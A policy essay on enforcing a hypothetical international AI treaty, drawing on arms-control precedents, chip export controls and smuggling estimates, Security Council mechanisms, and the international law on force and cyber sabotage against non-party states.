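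## What could be done about violators and outsiders, and what the precedents show

When the parties to an AI treaty learn that a government has hidden a training run or expelled inspectors, they still have to respond. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "after detection—what?" He argued that even very good inspectors will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction to a violation. Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), the source of the quotation, tested Iklé's pessimism against the next forty years.

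Iklé's study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960), had already set out the basic idea that a government will cheat unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. By the rule already applied to treaty cheats and sabotage, deterring a project requires that other states have at least a *G* / (*G* + *L*) chance of stopping it, where *G* is the gain from success and *L* the loss if stopped. With *G* at 100 and *L* at 20, that is 83%. To stop the project, they have to detect it, agree on a response and carry out that response. If these steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, each needs about a 94% chance of success to reach 83% overall.

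If other states can impose penalties worth 60 on a government that already has a nuclear bomb, its gain falls from 100 to 40, and a 67% chance of stopping the project is enough to deter it. A government that controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore such penalties, as Shulman and Armstrong warned, which would raise the required chance back to 83%. If it lost control of the superintelligence, punishing the government would be pointless. So penalties for building a superintelligence have to start before the project finishes, unless governments doubt that success would protect them from punishment.

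Iklé expected little from what he called restorative measures, which only return the injured state to where it would have been without the treaty. The cheater then loses nothing by trying, an attitude he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, *L* is zero, so only certainty deters cheating. The Vienna Convention's default remedy is restorative in this sense, because it lets the other parties resume what they had given up.

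Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than before, for example by provoking a larger arms build-up than the one the treaty stopped. Iklé thought they would deter cheating better, but the injured state has to bear the burden of them and risk more military competition. In AI, the equivalent would be to race harder, which would add to the danger the treaty is meant to reduce. The punishment therefore has to take another form, such as restricting chips or trade, or using force.

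### Governments that cheated

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, examined four violations and how other states answered them.

| Violation | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty, 1919–1935 | Britain and France threatened occupation, but had tired of enforcement by 1927 | Germany rearmed, which contributed to the Second World War |
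| Soviet Union, radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1983–1993 | The United States demanded for more than six years that Moscow dismantle it | Moscow gave way peacefully |
| Iraq, UN disarmament resolutions, 1991–2003 | Inspections, sanctions, air strikes in 1998, then invasion | War settled the question |
| North Korea, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later deals, 1992–2009 | Threats, inducements and sanctions | Still unresolved |

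Nobody deterred any of these violations. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is skewed because they chose only cases in which someone cheated, but they add that unbroken arms control agreements are rare. Chayes (2006), a former under secretary of the US Air Force, points out in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, however, that the two Cold War superpowers seldom violated their agreements with each other, although those agreements were shallow.

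Koch and colleagues think the outcome may depend most on which side cares more. In three of the four cases, the violator cared much more about breaking the agreement than the enforcers did about upholding it. In the fourth, the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, the United States cared as much as the Soviet Union did, and for longer. A change of government in Moscow also helped. America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious violation, and Koch and colleagues think the allies would not have pressed the issue for six years if they had been parties to the treaty.

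An AI treaty might do better on this count, because a government that expects a foreign project to kill its own citizens has as much at stake as the builder, though one that sees the project as a commercial head start does not. The Krasnoyarsk case is also a poor guide to timing. Six years of demands worked because the unfinished radar could not hurt anyone in the meantime, whereas most of the AI projects that worry treaty drafters would finish in months.

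The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the danger of acting on bad evidence. Chayes writes that UN inspectors were closer to the truth than American intelligence before the invasion, and thinks their presence until 1998 may have helped persuade Saddam Hussein to get rid of his weapons. Roberts writes that allies had come to distrust American accusations after earlier ones failed to convince them, such as the claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxins in Southeast Asia. He adds that allies must sometimes find it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in a punishment. Washington would face both this distrust and this reluctance if it accused a third country of running a hidden training cluster. Accusations from a technical body with both Chinese and American staff would be harder to dismiss.

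Koch and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which violations are likely and how they would respond. Preparing publicly for a partner to cheat is awkward, but it would speed up decisions, and delay is especially harmful under an AI treaty. The parties could list a few unmistakable violations, such as expelling inspectors or moving chips out of a declared site, and agree that shipments of chips and spare parts stop automatically when one occurs.

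The US Senate might make inspections under an AI treaty difficult. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations, but Chayes recounts that the Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the treaty in 1997. One let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and another barred samples from leaving the country. No president had used the power to refuse by 2006, but the sample rule had caused real trouble, and Chayes worried that other states would copy it. If the Senate attached the same conditions to an AI treaty, China would presumably demand equal treatment, and the two countries that matter most could then refuse inspections.

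### Nuclear weapons: nearly everyone joined

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits its other members not to acquire them. About 190 states have joined. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it before joining, and Argentina and Brazil also gave up their nuclear ambitions. This is a good record, though the treaty was not the only cause, since many of its members also had American or Soviet protection.

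India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The treaty put no obligation on them, and occasional sanctions by other countries did not make them disarm. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited the threat of sanctions with helping to change its leaders' minds. North Korea left in January 2003, claiming that it had only one day of its three months' notice left. It tested a bomb in October 2006 and has tested five more since.

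The Security Council imposed its heaviest sanctions on North Korea after that first test. They have made the country poorer, but it still has the bomb. Deterrence makes this bearable for its neighbours, as Shulman and Armstrong argued of new nuclear powers in general, and that is the main reason the NPT's success does not carry over to AI. Four failures among nearly 200 states is a good result for a treaty meant to keep the number of nuclear powers small. An AI treaty would have failed if four states had each built a superintelligence they could not control.

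Two lessons from the NPT seem to apply. First, most states that could build a dangerous technology will refrain if their neighbours do and a powerful ally protects them, so the holdouts may be few enough to watch individually. Second, a right to leave on short notice is dangerous when the leaver keeps what it built as a member, so MIRI's draft treaty requires a departing state to hand over its hardware.

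### Iran: force against a member

Iran belongs to the NPT, and other states have tried almost every enforcement tool against it. The United Nations and individual governments imposed sanctions, and a computer worm damaged its centrifuges. A 2015 agreement gave it sanctions relief in exchange for limits on its nuclear program, but the United States withdrew in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and on 28 February 2026 they attacked Iran again.

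The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that he saw no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The bombing probably set back the visible part of the programme. But before the first strikes Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not been able to account for it since June 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Nor do they know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit for the first time on the day the bombing began.

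Diplomacy has not reopened the sites to inspectors. In June 2026 the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding that Iran disclose its remaining uranium and let inspectors in (Israel National News, *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities*, 2026). Later that month the two sides in the war signed a 14-point memorandum (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). IAEA chief Grossi said the deal granted access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant any (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

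By November Iran was allowing inspections only at its Bushehr power station. It told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring elsewhere while the American president was threatening to attack again. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to advance towards a weapon. It also reported that the deputy foreign minister had suggested requests for access might be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. According to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, the chairman of parliament's national security committee said that legislators had drafted and registered bills to leave the NPT, and that parliament was ready to pass them if the country's leaders decided to withdraw.

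Nobody outside Iran knows what its programme would look like without the strikes, so it would be wrong to conclude that force failed. But the strikes made it much harder to find out what remains, and force and inspection seem to undermine each other. A government that expects an attack has good reason to keep out people who can report where its equipment is. An AI treaty that relies on inspectors and also threatens to bomb violators would have this problem from the start, unless members were confident that only a clear violation would trigger an attack.

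An attack on an AI project would also leave behind something like the missing uranium. Destroying a data centre would destroy chips, which take a long time to replace under an embargo, but not copies of the model stored elsewhere or the engineers' knowledge. An attack late in a project could therefore leave a government with a nearly finished model, a grievance and no inspectors. An attack while the data centre was still under construction would avoid most of this, but it would have to rest on much weaker evidence.

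### Trade limits that brought outsiders in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with outsiders much more easily. Under its Article 4, parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties, then stop exporting to them, and later ban some products containing the chemicals. A state that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.Org.

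The trade limits worked partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes, rich countries paid poorer ones' conversion costs, and no government thought that making refrigerants would let it dominate the world. An AI treaty could offer a similar bargain to countries that want AI mainly to run hospitals and businesses, by supplying chips and services only to members. But losing customers would matter little to a government set on building superintelligence.

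One clause of Article 4 would be worth copying. It lets parties trade with a non-party if they determine at their meeting that the state complies with the rules and reports its data. An AI treaty could use such a clause for Taiwan, which China would not accept as a party.

The protocol also dealt with a serious violation. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen since about 2012, although governments had reported no new production. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. It is encouraging that Beijing corrected a violation that foreign scientists exposed. But it took about six years to notice the problem, a delay that the ozone layer could tolerate.

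The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar penalty for staying out. Members may not sell outsiders certain chemicals that are useful in both weapons and ordinary industry, as Roberts notes. This is a precedent for denying outsiders a dual-use product, as the MIRI draft would do with chips. It also shows the method's limits. Nearly every state has joined the convention, but North Korea, the country that worries its neighbours most, has stayed out despite the penalty.

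### Chip controls since 2022

The United States has already tried to keep AI hardware from a rival, restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightening the rules a year later. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American companies would probably have bought more anyway, so the controls do not explain the whole gap. Production forecasts are better evidence of the controls' effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, which the controls also restrict, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028.

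Smuggling has offset part of this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on evidence about chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers and about the market for banned chips inside China. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips, which would be about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year (CNAS (2025)).

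Customs records support this too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips. This is a guess, based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud come to light, and the true figure could be 10% or 80%. A 25% chance of detection is far below the 83% in the earlier example, but a large project needs many shipments. If it needed ten, each with an independent 25% chance of discovery, investigators would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one. One discovery can also expose earlier deals by the same smuggler.

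Acting on a discovery takes much longer. American officials noticed suspicious activity around Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. The investigation was still open in November 2026, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. In the most prominent case, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro has pleaded not guilty to conspiring to divert servers through a Southeast Asian company to Chinese customers (The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*). Prosecutors rightly have to prove such cases in court, but a treaty that waited for convictions would act years too late.

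Other governments' laws leave gaps as well. Taiwan has been prosecuting a ring accused of smuggling 74 servers to China and trying to send another 56, which the coast guard seized in May. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that prosecutors relied on charges such as forgery and breach of trust because Taiwan's own rules did not match the American controls. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so the smugglers' customers face little legal risk.

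In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced restrictions on remote access that are meant to close some of these gaps. They also require licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the department considers likely routes to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. The department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Trager and colleagues would similarly make every certified state police its trade with outsiders, but under the American rules Washington alone decides which countries fall short.

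The remote-access rule would still be too loose for a strict AI treaty. It applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Those chips could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 15 days.

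Chip controls are the closest precedent to an AI treaty, and they show that denying chips can slow a large, rich country with its own chip industry. A treaty that included China would start from a better position, because the Chinese government would have agreed to police the market where smuggled chips are now sold. Most other outsiders could not make advanced chips. But smuggling is already large enough to matter. If a state gathered 660,000 H100s in one place, which no Chinese buyer appears to have done, it could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 18 days.

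### Does enforcement make treaties work?

These cases are a small, hand-picked sample of treaties. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic synthesis of research on treaties' effects, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to Hoffman's article for the international nonprofit Democracy Without Borders. They pooled the 82 better studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects.

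Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve the other treaties, including those on security, so *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, advises governments to use enforcement more. The synthesis also found that the treaties that worked did so more by changing what governments regard as normal than through slower legal processes.

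This finding moderately supports putting penalties into an AI treaty. It concerns what enforcement could achieve, since few treaties outside trade and finance have real enforcement to study. Governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make it look more effective than it is. It is also hard to measure how many wars or bombs an arms control treaty prevented.

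Members of a trade treaty can enforce it themselves. If one country raises a tariff illegally, the country it hurts can raise one in return, so each member's access to foreign markets depends on its own behaviour. Disarmament treaties need independent inspection because every state has an interest in whether one state complies, according to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*. Restraint on AI is more like disarmament, but chips and AI services are traded, so a breach could be punished by withholding them. That would be a form of trade retaliation, the one kind of enforcement with a good record.

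### Binding everyone through the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose obligations on states that never specifically agreed to them. By joining the UN, states agree under Article 25 of its Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, including ones they might later reject. The Council used this power in Resolution 1540 of April 2004, soon after the exposure of a Pakistani network that sold nuclear technology. The resolution obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and to control related materials. It binds India, Israel and Pakistan although they never joined the NPT.

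*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention already provide a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so states would only need to clarify their existing duties, though it concedes that they would probably struggle to agree even on this clarification.

A similar resolution on AI could declare uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to international peace and require every state to prohibit private training runs above a ceiling, license large clusters and report chip sales. This approach would suit AI better than nuclear weapons in one respect, because private companies train most frontier models. A government that tolerated a dangerous company on its territory would be breaking international law. But Resolution 1540 does not restrict governments' own weapons programmes, so an AI resolution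 copied from it would not cover state laboratories. The Council has also mostly left compliance with Resolution 1540 to a committee that collects national reports.

Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution, so the Council cannot impose restraint on the two leading AI powers. It could extend a deal those two had already made to all other states, provided that Britain, France and Russia did not object. Roberts thought in 2001 that the Council's ability to enforce arms control depended on whether its major powers saw enough benefit to themselves. The record since then has been mixed. The five agreed on sanctions against North Korea for about a decade, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

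Negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal found a way to prevent a veto in the UN Security Council from blocking the return of sanctions. Under the resolution that endorsed the deal, if a participant reported a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but China and Russia refused to recognise them.

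An AI treaty could adopt the same mechanism. The Council could approve chip sanctions in advance and suspend them for every state in good standing. One accuser could then restore them against a state, and that state's friends could not prevent it. The Iranian case suggests that this would settle only whether the sanctions legally apply, because sanctions hurt much less when China ignores them. Because an accuser could also abuse this power, neither superpower is likely to accept being subject to it.

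### Does international law already require restraint?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI whether or not they sign a treaty. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against potentially irreversible harm. They argue that this principle and the right to life in human rights law together oblige governments to regulate AI development now.

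In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. The duty binds states even outside the climate treaties and includes regulating private companies. A lawyer could try to argue by analogy that a government must not let a company on its territory endanger everyone else.

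But the precautionary principle's status is contested, and the danger from AI is much harder to prove in court than that from greenhouse gases. The human rights half of the argument is weakest against China, where it matters most, because China has never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so neither would have to answer such a case unless it agreed to. And a duty to regulate leaves each government free to decide that its present rules are enough.

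If other states accepted the duty as customary law, though, a state that never joined the treaty could still breach it. Under the law of state responsibility, an injured state may answer a breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. Countermeasures may not involve force, and lawyers dispute whether uninjured states may take them. Even without a customary rule, treaty members could refuse to sell chips to an outsider, because states are generally free to choose their customers and trade agreements usually contain a national security exception.

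### Sabotage and force against a non-party

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to use force against any state, whether or not that state has joined an AI treaty. The exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence, and the MIRI draft relies on self-defence. A state that bombed an outsider's data centre on that ground would have to claim a right to defend itself before any armed attack had happened.

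Some lawyers accept this when the threat is imminent. The classic test comes from a dispute over an American steamer, the *Caroline*, which British forces destroyed in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The threat from a laboratory that is months from an uncertain result does not meet that test. Advocates of early action can reply that the last chance to stop a superintelligence might come long before it does any harm. That argument has some merit, but it would justify an attack on any rival's research that a government found frightening enough.

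In a similar case, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had begun to operate, and called this self-defence. Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. Chayes argues more generally that the threat of force can push a government to develop weapons in secret to deter the next attack.

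The United States joined the 2025 attacks on Iran and told the Council that its bombing was collective self-defence. In November 2026 a joint statement by Iran, China and Russia said that the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites violated the Charter's ban on force, and that normal inspections could resume only after credible assurances against further attacks. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* carries the text. The broadcaster is run by Hezbollah and the article is openly partisan, but the position is consistent with what Iran told the IAEA directly. China would have to abandon this position to support the MIRI draft, which allows force against states outside the treaty.

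The law on cyber sabotage is less clear. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, classified Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically destroyed centrifuges. Code that corrupted a training run would destroy data and waste time but cause no physical damage, and governments disagree about whether such an intrusion is illegal. A state that wanted to stop an outsider's project would probably start with cyber sabotage, partly because it might never have to defend the operation in public. If it moved on to missiles, it would need to show other governments its evidence, and after Iraq many of them would ask to see it first.
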